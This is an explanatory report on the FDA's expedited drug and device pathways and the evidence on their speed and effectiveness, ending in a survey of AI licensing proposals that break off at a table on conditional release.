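# FDA Accelerated Approval and Breakthrough Designations as Models for AI Licensing

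## How do the FDA's expedited pathways work?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and high-risk medical devices in the United States. The ordinary route to a decision takes years, so Congress and the FDA have created several expedited pathways that let some products reach patients sooner. People who want governments to license artificial intelligence have used the agency as a model. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several such proposals, including Gary Marcus's call at a 2023 congressional hearing for an FDA-like regime to evaluate large-scale deployments of AI. Many of these proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

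If AI models needed a licence, the FDA's expedited pathways would offer two quite different precedents for licensing beneficial ones sooner. Fast track and the two breakthrough programmes (one for drugs, one for devices) speed up testing and review but don't change the legal standard for approval. Accelerated approval changes what a company must prove before it can sell a drug. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer.

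### Ordinary approval

The U.S. Code's *New drugs* prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company behind the drug, known as the sponsor, begins with laboratory and animal tests, then files an investigational new drug application for permission to test in people. Human trials usually run in three phases. Phase I checks for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers, while Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients with the disease. The sponsor submits the results and manufacturing data in a very large dossier, which the FDA uses to decide whether sales may begin. After approval, the agency inspects factories and collects reports of adverse events. It can also demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

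To approve a drug, the FDA must find that it is safe and that there is "substantial evidence" that it works, normally from well-controlled trials. The number of trials required is currently in dispute. In February 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary moved away from a long-standing requirement of two major trials, according to HealthDay's *New FDA Proposal Aims to Help Patients With Hard-to-Treat Diseases* (2026). By July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas was retreating from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to the headline of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. It is unclear whether the change on trials will last.

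Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of regime "approval regulation." A firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, did not fit this definition because it made developers report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them. Under approval regulation, the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the regime's main cost is the experiments, not the agency's decision. A pathway that changes the required trials can therefore save much more time than one that only speeds up the review.

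### Four pathways compared

Fast track and the breakthrough programmes give a product a designation while the company is still developing it. Accelerated approval is a form of approval, with conditions.

| Pathway | Test for entry | Evidence needed | What the firm receives | How the firm can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track (1997) | Serious or life-threatening condition; potential to meet an unmet medical need | No clinical data necessary | Help with development, faster review, rolling submission | Drug no longer meets the test |
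| Breakthrough Therapy designation (2012) | Serious or life-threatening condition; possible substantial improvement over existing therapy | Preliminary clinical evidence | Intensive advice, senior staff, help with trial design | Later data disappoint, or a rival drug raises the bar |
| Breakthrough Devices Program (2016) | More effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, plus one of four further criteria | "Reasonable expectation" of meeting the criteria | Early advice, priority review | Device no longer meets the criteria, with an exception for rival breakthrough devices |
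| Accelerated approval (1992) | Serious or life-threatening condition; meaningful benefit over existing treatment | Effect on a surrogate endpoint or early clinical result "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | Permission to sell before proof of clinical benefit | Failed or neglected confirmatory trial, other evidence against the drug, misleading promotion |

### Faster work, same standard

Fast track is the easiest pathway to qualify for. Its terms, like those of the other drug pathways, are in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. A company can apply as soon as it files to begin human trials, when it may have only laboratory and animal results. The most concrete benefit is rolling review, in which the FDA can start reading the finished parts of an application while the company completes the rest. Early clinical data must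 first suggest that the drug may be effective, and the company must supply a schedule and pay the fee. The official review clock still starts only when the application is complete.

Breakthrough Therapy designation requires early results from patients, not just potential. Those results must indicate that the drug may be substantially better than existing therapy on at least one clinically significant endpoint. In return, the company mostly gets more time with experienced FDA staff. The agency may hold meetings throughout development, involve senior managers and appoint a project lead to link the different scientific teams. It may also help design efficient trials, such as those that expose as few patients as possible to a treatment that may work less well. Better design can make a trial smaller or shorter, so the designation can affect testing as well as review. But Congress specified in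 the U.S. Code that nothing in the section on these designations changes the standards of evidence for approval. The FDA has 60 days to answer a request for either designation.

The FDA can rescind either drug designation if the drug stops meeting the test. With Breakthrough Therapy, this can happen through no fault of the company, because if a competitor wins approval first, the company's drug must be compared with a better "existing therapy." A company that loses the designation loses the extra attention but can still finish its trials and apply in the ordinary way.

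Congress extended the idea to medical devices in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page, the program is open to devices on any of the three main routes to market: premarket approval, the most demanding; 510(k) clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale; and De Novo classification, for new types of device with lower risk. A device must promise more effective treatment or diagnosis and meet one of four further criteria. The reference site BCI Intel, in *Breakthrough device*, summarises these as breakthrough technology, the absence of approved alternatives, significant advantages over existing approved ones, or availability in the best interest of patients, which is a broad criterion.

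The evidence for designation can be thin because the FDA decides before the device has been through review. *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023), a National Institutes of Health guide for innovators, mentions published articles, preliminary studies and design documents as possible support. A company that receives the designation can ask for "sprint" discussions to settle a particular issue quickly, and can seek the FDA's agreement on a clinical protocol before running the trial. Its later submissions get priority review. The FDA can withdraw the designation, but the device statute, unlike the drug one, stops it from doing so merely because another breakthrough device has reached the market. Designation does not give a company permission to sell the device. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorised 185 breakthrough devices, including some narrow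 AI products such as Paige Prostate, software that helps pathologists to find prostate cancer.

Priority review sets the FDA a goal of acting on an application within six months, compared with ten for a standard review, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *FDA Regulatory Definitions*. It shortens the wait after the trials but doesn't change the trials themselves. A drug can have priority review alongside any of the other programmes.

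Congress also created two narrower drug programmes in 2016. One gives cell and tissue therapies benefits much like those of Breakthrough Therapy designation. The other gets antibacterial and antifungal drugs to market sooner by limiting their use. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve such a drug for a limited group of patients with unmet needs even without full evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks for a broader population. The usual evidence standards apply within the limited group, and the label and advertising must carry the words "Limited Population".

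### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval came out of the HIV epidemic. In the late 1980s AIDS was almost always fatal, and the FDA had approved only one drug against the virus, AZT, in 1987. Activists argued that dying patients could not wait for the agency's normal process. The most visible group, ACT UP, staged a mass protest at FDA headquarters in October 1988. HIV destroys CD4 cells, immune cells that doctors can count from a blood sample. A drug's effect on the count appears long before its effect on survival, so the count offered a possible shortcut. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, didanosine, largely on the basis of CD4 counts.

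The agency then generalized the approach in rules it proposed in April 1992 and issued that December, according to the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions*. Congress put the pathway into statute in 1997. In 2012 it told the FDA to consider how severe and how rare or common a condition is, and whether patients have other treatments.

Using a surrogate endpoint involves claiming both that the drug changes the surrogate and that changing the surrogate helps patients. Accelerated approval lowers the standard of evidence only for the second claim. For example, a company must still produce substantial evidence that its drug shrinks tumours, but tumour shrinkage need only be "reasonably likely" to predict longer life or another clinical benefit. Under the U.S. Code, support for that prediction may come from epidemiology, knowledge of how the disease works, or other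 evidence outside well-controlled trials. A company may also use a clinical result that appears before death or irreversible harm and is reasonably likely to predict the drug's effect on them.

Regular approvals, like accelerated ones, can rest on surrogate endpoints if researchers have studied the surrogate extensively and validated it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a JAMA study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. The 1992 rules were new because they let drugs onto the market while the link between surrogate and benefit was still uncertain, and required the company to resolve the uncertainty afterwards.

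The company runs a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug delivers the benefit predicted from its surrogate endpoint. If it does, the FDA lifts the trial requirement and the approval becomes a regular one, a step known as conversion. The FDA grants and converts approvals separately for each indication (a specific use for which it has approved a drug), so one drug can hold a regular approval for one cancer and an accelerated approval for another. Until conversion, the label must describe the uncertainty about benefit, and the FDA can require the company to submit promotional material before using it. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA advises against using the pathway where an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

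The FDA acknowledges two drawbacks of accelerated approval. Patients may take on the risks of a drug that turns out not to help them. And because the trials before approval are generally smaller or shorter than usual, less is known about rare or delayed side effects when sales begin. Both drawbacks grow the longer the confirmatory trial takes.

### The 2022 reform

Some confirmatory trials started late or stalled, partly because approval makes recruitment harder. A patient who can get a drug on prescription has little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. The company also has less incentive to finish the trial once its drug is on the market.

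Congress responded in December 2022 with amendments in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set period afterwards. It must specify the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress roughly every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report.

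The original rules already let the FDA withdraw a drug if the company had not pursued its trial with due diligence, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains. Before Congress gave it explicit authority, the FDA had also begun to insist that certain companies have trials under way, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The reform turned that practice into a legal power and tied due diligence to the conditions set at approval, which makes a lack of diligence easier to show.

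It also set up a quicker procedure for withdrawal. Earlier law entitled the company to an informal hearing. Now the FDA must give notice and an explanation, offer a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, allow a written appeal, and take and answer public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet advised on the matter. The U.S. Code sets no deadline for these steps, so the speed of a withdrawal still depends a good deal on the agency.

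FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains what counts as "under way". The agency generally intends to look for a target completion date consistent with diligent work, progress and plans that make timely completion credible, and enrolment that has begun. If it expects recruitment to become especially difficult after approval, it may want enrolment finished before approval. It allows exceptions, for example for some very rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection when the outbreak needed to test it has not yet happened.

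The same document describes a trial design that avoids much of the problem. A company runs one trial, measures the surrogate endpoint at a planned early point to support accelerated approval, and continues the trial until it can measure clinical benefit. A company can also run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who cannot get the drug under its approved indication. In oncology, the FDA puts the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit at about three years.

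This guidance is not binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026. Several newer initiatives are also unfinished. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on individualised therapies, such as genome editing, for diseases with too few patients for randomised trials. In June, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) proposed a pilot programme to shorten the time before a drug's first human trial. On October 14 the FDA (2026) announced that it would design a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs, beginning with a public meeting two weeks later to collect views on its contents.

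## Do the expedited pathways bring effective products to patients sooner?

The expedited pathways probably bring drugs to patients sooner, by roughly one to three years. How well the drugs work varies a lot. Those with Breakthrough Therapy designation tend to be better than average, but for more than half of the older accelerated approvals for cancer, the drug has not yet been shown to help patients live longer or better. Follow-up is the weakest part of the record. Companies have often finished confirmatory trials late, and the FDA has often accepted one surrogate endpoint as confirmation of another.

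### Time saved

Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, looked at 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. They measured the time from a company's request to begin human trials to its application for approval. The median was 7.2 years for drugs that used none of the three main programmes, 5.2 years for breakthrough drugs and 4.9 years for drugs with accelerated approval. The median for fast-track drugs was 6.6 years, close enough to 7.2 that the difference could be due to chance.

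These are raw comparisons, so they may overstate the pathways' effect. A drug that plainly works may get through its trials quickly with or without help from the FDA. Chandra, Kao and colleagues tried to address this problem for Breakthrough Therapy designation in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2022). They used an algorithm to match 60 drugs that had the designation with similar drugs from before 2012, which might have qualified if the programme had existed. They did the same for drugs without the designation, then compared how development times had changed in each group. Any general trend in drug development should affect both groups, so they attributed the difference between the two changes to the programme.

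They estimated that the designation cut late-stage clinical development time by 23%. It had no detectable effect on the length of the FDA's review, so the time saved seems to have come from the trials. Breakthrough trials became less complex, and inexperienced firms benefited the most, presumably because they had the most to learn from FDA staff. Stern (2024), a co-author of that paper, later used comparison drugs chosen by FDA experts and estimated that the designation cut the time from the end of Phase II to approval by 30%. The two estimates are fairly similar despite the different comparison groups. However, the first study did not directly match drugs on the strength of their early results, so some of the 23% may be due to breakthrough drugs being better rather than to the designation.

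Chandra and colleagues also checked whether breakthrough drugs were less safe. Breakthrough drugs had more reported adverse events than other drugs in the raw data, but no more per patient than their matched counterparts. This is reassuring about common, early side effects, but the reports covered only the first two to six months after approval, which is too short to reveal harms that take longer to appear.

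The time saved by accelerated approval is roughly how long patients would otherwise have waited for confirmation that a drug works. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval by August 2024. The median time to conversion was 3.1 years, close to the FDA's figure for oncology. Patients therefore get an effective drug about three years sooner, but they also spend a similar period taking any drug that doesn't work, which may harm them and displace a better treatment.

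### Do the drugs work?

*Association between FDA and EMA expedited approval programs and therapeutic value* (Hwang, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the programmes using ratings from four national health authorities and Prescrire, an independent non-profit. Of 267 rated drugs that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2017, at least one organisation gave a high rating to 45% of the expedited drugs and 13% of the others. After adjustment for other factors, breakthrough drugs had about four times the odds of a high rating. Priority review and fast track also had strong associations with high ratings, but accelerated approval had none.

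This is some evidence that the FDA is good at picking promising drugs for Breakthrough Therapy designation, but not that the designation makes them better. Most expedited drugs, including most breakthrough drugs, still received low ratings. By this period, 57% of new drugs were using at least one expedited programme, so expedited status had become too common to indicate much about quality.

Other evidence on breakthrough drugs is mixed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that, among cancer indications with accelerated approval, those that also had the breakthrough designation had about a quarter of the odds of later withdrawal. But the review *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes several small studies that disagree about whether breakthrough cancer drugs are more effective. A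 2018 JAMA study found that breakthrough approvals were generally based on shorter and smaller trials, according to The Scientist's *Questions Raised About Breakthrough Therapies' Clinical Support*. Doctors may not realise this. Hwang and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of specialists believed that a "breakthrough" label meant high-quality evidence of superiority over existing treatments.

The best-known study of accelerated approval is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024). It used public FDA data to identify 129 cancer indications granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 46 were approved from 2013 to 2017 and so had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%) and had not for 19 (41%). The other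 7 (15%) had no results yet.

Some press coverage reported this as 57% of the drugs having failed, which counts the seven pending indications as failures. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) more accurately reported that less than half had shown a benefit. Among the 39 indications with results, about half had shown one.

The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, which means that at least nine conversions came without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Liu and colleagues looked at the evidence behind all 48 conversions in their full sample:

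| Basis for conversion | Indications |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 |
| Progression-free survival (time alive without the cancer worsening) | 21 |
| Tumour response, with or without its duration | 7 |
| Converted despite a negative confirmatory trial | 1 |

So most conversions rested on evidence other than longer survival. The FDA's defenders can fairly reply that survival takes a long time to measure. Patients with a slow-growing cancer may live for years and move on to other treatments, which makes any survival difference between the trial groups harder to detect. Cliff partly accepts this. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research, he recommends emphasizing survival for highly lethal cancers and good quality-of-life data for less aggressive ones. He worries that the FDA loses leverage when it converts an approval on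 weak evidence, because it then becomes harder to make the company finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

Of the 48 conversions, 30 were for a different indication from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment. Testing the drug in a different group of patients makes recruitment easier, but may not settle whether it works for the original group, particularly if the result is negative. FDA oncologists Gautam Mehta and Richard Pazdur made a related point in the drugs' favour in a 2024 article, arguing that a failed trial does not always mean the drug has failed.

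Cancer drugs may also make the pathway look worse than it is. In *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization*, Vokinger, Kesselheim and colleagues (2022) found that German, French or Canadian agencies gave high ratings to 36% of accelerated approvals for cancer and 53% of those for other diseases. The non-cancer figure covers only 15 indications, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

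### A few large successes

Counting indications gives a drug that transforms a disease the same weight as one that adds a few weeks of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) instead combines trial results with data on drug use to estimate how much longer patients lived with early access than they would have on standard treatment. It covers about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Between 2012 and 2020, these patients received cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals, before the FDA had converted the approval to a regular one or withdrawn it.

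Early access added about 76,000 years of life in total, or roughly five months per patient. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Nearly half of the indications produced no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly treat as good value. The model set the gain to zero for drugs without survival data, so it may understate the benefits somewhat.

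Naci and colleagues name imatinib (Gleevec) as a success, though it came before the period they studied. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for chronic myeloid leukaemia in May 2001, because it returned patients' blood counts to normal and suppressed the abnormal chromosome that drives the disease. The agency converted this to regular approval in December 2003. In the main trial in newly diagnosed patients, an estimated 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive ten years later. Many patients would have died if the drug had been delayed by two or three years.

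Makena is the usual example of accelerated approval failing. The FDA approved this hormone injection in February 2011 for women at risk of giving birth prematurely. An earlier trial had shown fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency took as a surrogate for healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, showed neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and a hearing did not take place until October 2022. The agency withdrew the approval in April 2023, after Makena had been on sale for twelve years, more than three of them after the negative result.

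We should expect a pathway that accepts uncertain drugs to approve some that are later withdrawn, as Makena was. If the FDA never had to withdraw an accelerated approval, it would probably be demanding too much evidence beforehand and delaying drugs like imatinib. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, call this an expected trade-off. I find this a convincing defence of having some withdrawals, but it doesn't justify taking a long time to make them.

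Slow follow-up also reduces the pathway's value. Naci and colleagues point out that a very good drug tends to pass its confirmatory trial quickly, which limits how many patients benefit from the early start, while a poor drug can remain on the market longer without confirmation and reach more people. In breast cancer, indications with a survival benefit were converted to regular approval or withdrawn after an average of 16 months, compared with 36 months for those without one.

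### Are the follow-up studies done?

*Development Times, Clinical Testing, Postmarket Follow-up, and Safety Risks* (2014), by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg, examined drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to conduct further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26. These figures include drugs approved by the ordinary route, so they measure the FDA's follow-up system generally rather than confirmatory trials alone.

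Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA and later co-wrote *An FDA for AI*, responded with a commentary titled *Can Expedited FDA Drug Approval Without Expedited Follow-up Be Trusted?* (2014). Faster approval leaves some of the evidence to be gathered after the drug goes on sale. If the later studies don't happen, the regulator has permanently lowered its standard of evidence, even if the approval required them.

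More recent figures for cancer are better, though still not good. Of the 102 indications that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval, 21 had received accelerated approval before their confirmatory trials began. Those 21 took a median of 5.6 years to convert, compared with 2.8 years for the rest. The earlier start may not explain the whole difference, because companies may also be keener to start trials of drugs they expect to succeed. Indications whose confirmatory trials showed a high clinical benefit converted in 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. The researchers therefore suggest that patients and doctors treat a long delay as a warning sign.

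That cohort leaves out the failures. In their study of withdrawals, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues identified 167 cancer indications granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still awaiting an outcome. Nine of the 31 withdrawn indications were withdrawn because there were no confirmatory data, rather than because a trial had poor results. Withdrawal took a median of 7.3 years when no confirmatory trial was under way at approval, nearly twice as long as when one was.

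Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over their study period, but the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Confirmatory trials are still often late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) covers drugs that the FDA approved based on trials with no control group. Of 67 still awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials. Many of these approvals probably predate the 2022 reform, so it is too early to say whether the FDA's new powers are working.

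Parikh and colleagues used health records to study the use of drugs for five cancer indications that were all withdrawn after negative trials. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of the new treatments that eligible patients started used one of these drugs. The share fell from 36% before the negative trial was published to 16% afterwards, so doctors did respond to the evidence. But in stomach cancer, where withdrawal came three years after the negative trial, the share after publication was still 39%. We can't infer from these figures how often accelerated approvals fail, because the researchers deliberately chose failures.

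### Deadlines and priority vouchers

Pressure to decide quickly may also lead to safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the review deadlines that the FDA accepted in 1992 in exchange for fees from companies. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. A plausible explanation is that reviewers with doubts felt pushed into a decision. FDA officials disputed the data, and Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a 2012 analysis.

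Chandra and colleagues cite some studies that link shorter reviews to more adverse events and others that find no such link. Carpenter's result is about decisions made close to a deadline, which need not come from the shortest reviews, so both it and the studies that find no link could be right.

The Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which the FDA announced in June 2025 without new legislation, have made the question more pressing. The vouchers do not change the legal standard for approval, but the agency aims to decide on a holder's application within one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Companies can qualify by addressing a public health crisis or an unmet medical need, but also by moving manufacturing to the United States.

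The FDA named the first voucher recipients in October 2025 and announced the first approval that December. That approval was for a US-made version of Augmentin XR, a long-established antibiotic, so we can learn very little from it about how well a two-month review would work for a new drug. Even the earliest voucher products have been on sale for only about a year, which is too short to judge their longer-term safety. If Carpenter is right about deadlines, I would expect to see the problem most clearly in this programme.

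### Devices

Only about 15% of designated breakthrough devices have reached the market so far, but many of the others are still in development. *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices* (2025) reports that the FDA took an average of 230 days to decide on breakthrough devices and 399 days on others through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. De Novo decisions took an average of 262 days for breakthrough devices and 338 for others, and 510(k) clearance times were practically the same for both groups.

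There is less evidence on safety. Craven's *Some breakthrough-designated devices have limited evidence supporting safety, effectiveness* (2025) describes a JAMA Internal Medicine study that found the FDA had reviewed most therapeutic breakthrough devices within its time goals, but that some had limited clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Companies had recalled eight breakthrough devices by the time of the 2025 comparison of decision times. It's hard to know whether eight is a lot without a recall rate for similar devices that lack the designation.

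High-risk cardiovascular devices that went through an older FDA programme, priority review, had higher recall rates than those with standard review, and their serious recalls came sooner, according to Healio's *Certain medical devices with FDA priority review have higher recall rates* (2020). Priority reviews of high-risk devices took longer than standard ones, with a median of 21 months against 14, according to RAPS, so haste is not the obvious explanation. The priority-review devices were often more complex and raised new scientific questions, which could explain both the long reviews and the recalls.

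Patients depend on the FDA to act when a device goes wrong. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in late 2025 that the agency did not have enough staff to oversee device recalls, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

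## What expedited pathways have been proposed or tried for AI?

Most AI licensing proposals that set lighter requirements for some systems do so because those systems appear safe rather than useful. Nobody appears to have worked out an AI version of accelerated approval, in which a developer could release a model on early evidence of benefit and would lose permission if later tests went badly.

The ideas so far fall into three groups. An exemption lets low-risk systems skip some or all of the licensing process, much as the FDA lets companies sell most low-risk devices without a review. Faster review keeps the requirements but moves high-benefit systems through them sooner, as the FDA's breakthrough programmes do. Conditional release, the only one of the three that resembles accelerated approval, lets a developer release a model before testing is complete, on terms such as restricted access,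 further tests or an expiry date.

### Exempting low-risk systems

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one. A developer would get the licence by showing that it had met safety standards, a process they compared to testing drugs before sale. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

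Their definition of a frontier model excludes narrow AI. They acknowledge that a narrow model that designs toxic compounds could be very dangerous, but they argue that more targeted laws would deal with it better.

The California Legislature considered a more detailed exemption in Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, so this was not a licensing bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Under the June 5, 2024 version, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by giving reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling someone to cause mass casualties with a biological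 weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A developer could claim the exemption before training if the model would be no more capable than another exempt model, or than a model outside the bill's scope that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer had to test the model after training to see whether it qualified. The exemption relieved the developer of several duties, including building in a shutdown capability, writing a safety protocol and submitting an annual certification.

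The developer made this decision itself and certified it to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If it tested the model after training, it could submit the certificate up to 30 days after release. A developer that made a good-faith error in exempting a model before training still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary requirements.

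The exemption could have saved developers a lot of work, but a model's benefits did not affect whether it qualified. A model good at discovering cancer drugs would have faced the same test as one good at writing advertisements, and might well have been less likely to pass, because some of the same biological knowledge is useful for making weapons. Later drafts dropped the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

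The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a licence in its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), a new federal agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions, while high-concern ones would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Permit holders would have to apply again after a substantial change to the model or its user base.

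Mowshowitz reports that the bill provides for a "fast-track" form of less than two pages. Examples of systems that should qualify include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Fast-track applicants would also pay no fees. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, says the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather forecasting models. The two descriptions are compatible if developers claim the exemption by filing the short form.

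All of the listed systems have a specialised purpose, and many are also useful. Mowshowitz objects that the decision should depend mainly on what a system can do, not on what its developer says it is for. This seems right for systems built on general-purpose models. A weather model can't do much besides forecast the weather, but a frontier model adapted to recommend films may still be able to write malicious code. Mowshowitz would prefer easy waivers for work that cannot create any new danger.

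CAIP simplified the exemption in its second model bill, the Responsible AI Act. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and narrow AI with limited applications. Anyone else would need independent auditors to confirm that the system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office would then review the audit, and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. A spending threshold is easier to apply than a list of benign uses, but it is a crude measure of risk, and it gets worse as developers become able to train equally dangerous models for less money.

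### Reviewing beneficial systems faster

Proposals for faster review are rarer, and they tend to base eligibility on something other than benefit. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine what regulators of foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on) could learn from the FDA. It concludes that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It recommends that regulators approve foundation models before they go on the market, with a second approval for some high-risk applications.

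The institute worries that compliance costs could keep out small developers and so benefit large companies. It suggests that policymakers may need to set less restrictive requirements for smaller companies with fewer users and support them through "streamlined regulatory pathways." The first suggestion is a partial exemption, and the second could mean faster review. Both depend on the company's size rather than the value of its model. Having few users limits some harms, such as the spread of false information, but offers little protection if one of those users is trying to build a weapon.

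Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead. His proposal follows the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft, and applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large computing threshold:

1. Before training, the developer obtains an authorisation that covers the model's details, a timeline, expected capabilities and security measures.
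2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets out the legal conditions of use and any continuing safety measures.

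This should save time, because the two sides settle the tests while the model is still training. The FDA similarly agrees on trial protocols with makers of breakthrough devices. However, Salvador's process gives every covered model the same early engagement, so it is an efficient ordinary pathway rather than an expedited one. His five main challenges for the scheme include regulatory overhead and the possibility that a computing threshold may fail to filter out safe models. He recommends research into better filters, which would improve the exemption for low-risk models without creating a preference for beneficial ones.

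Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also takes aviation as his model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic published a policy framework alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing an FAA-style testing regime for advanced models. Amodei separately calls for faster drug approval. Together, these proposals would place the expedited pathway at drug approval rather than at model approval, where an "FDA for AI" suggests it would be. A model that helped to discover medicines would go through the same safety testing as any other, but the medicines could reach patients sooner. Regulators would not have to predict a general-purpose model's benefits before its release, but benefits that come directly from using the model would not arrive any sooner.

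Faster review may remain undeveloped partly because ordinary review is undeveloped too, and it is hard to design a shorter review when nobody has settled what the full version contains. The institute mainly examined a framework that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. It found that OpenAI had specified the pre-emption of other laws far more fully than how to measure models, how to define thresholds or which institutions would assess models.

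Some proposals also do not clearly account for a model's benefits. The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, wants a mandatory, independent evaluation of every new frontier model, with "Is this model safe to release?" as the key question. The FDA instead weighs a drug's risks against its expected benefits, so it can tolerate severe side effects in a cancer drug. Anderljung and colleagues say in a footnote that deployment decisions should take account of benefits, but they do not suggest that more beneficial models should get priority.

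### Conditional release

The most developed ideas on conditional release are also in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels of assessed risk, each with its own deployment rules:

| Assessed risk | Deployment rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
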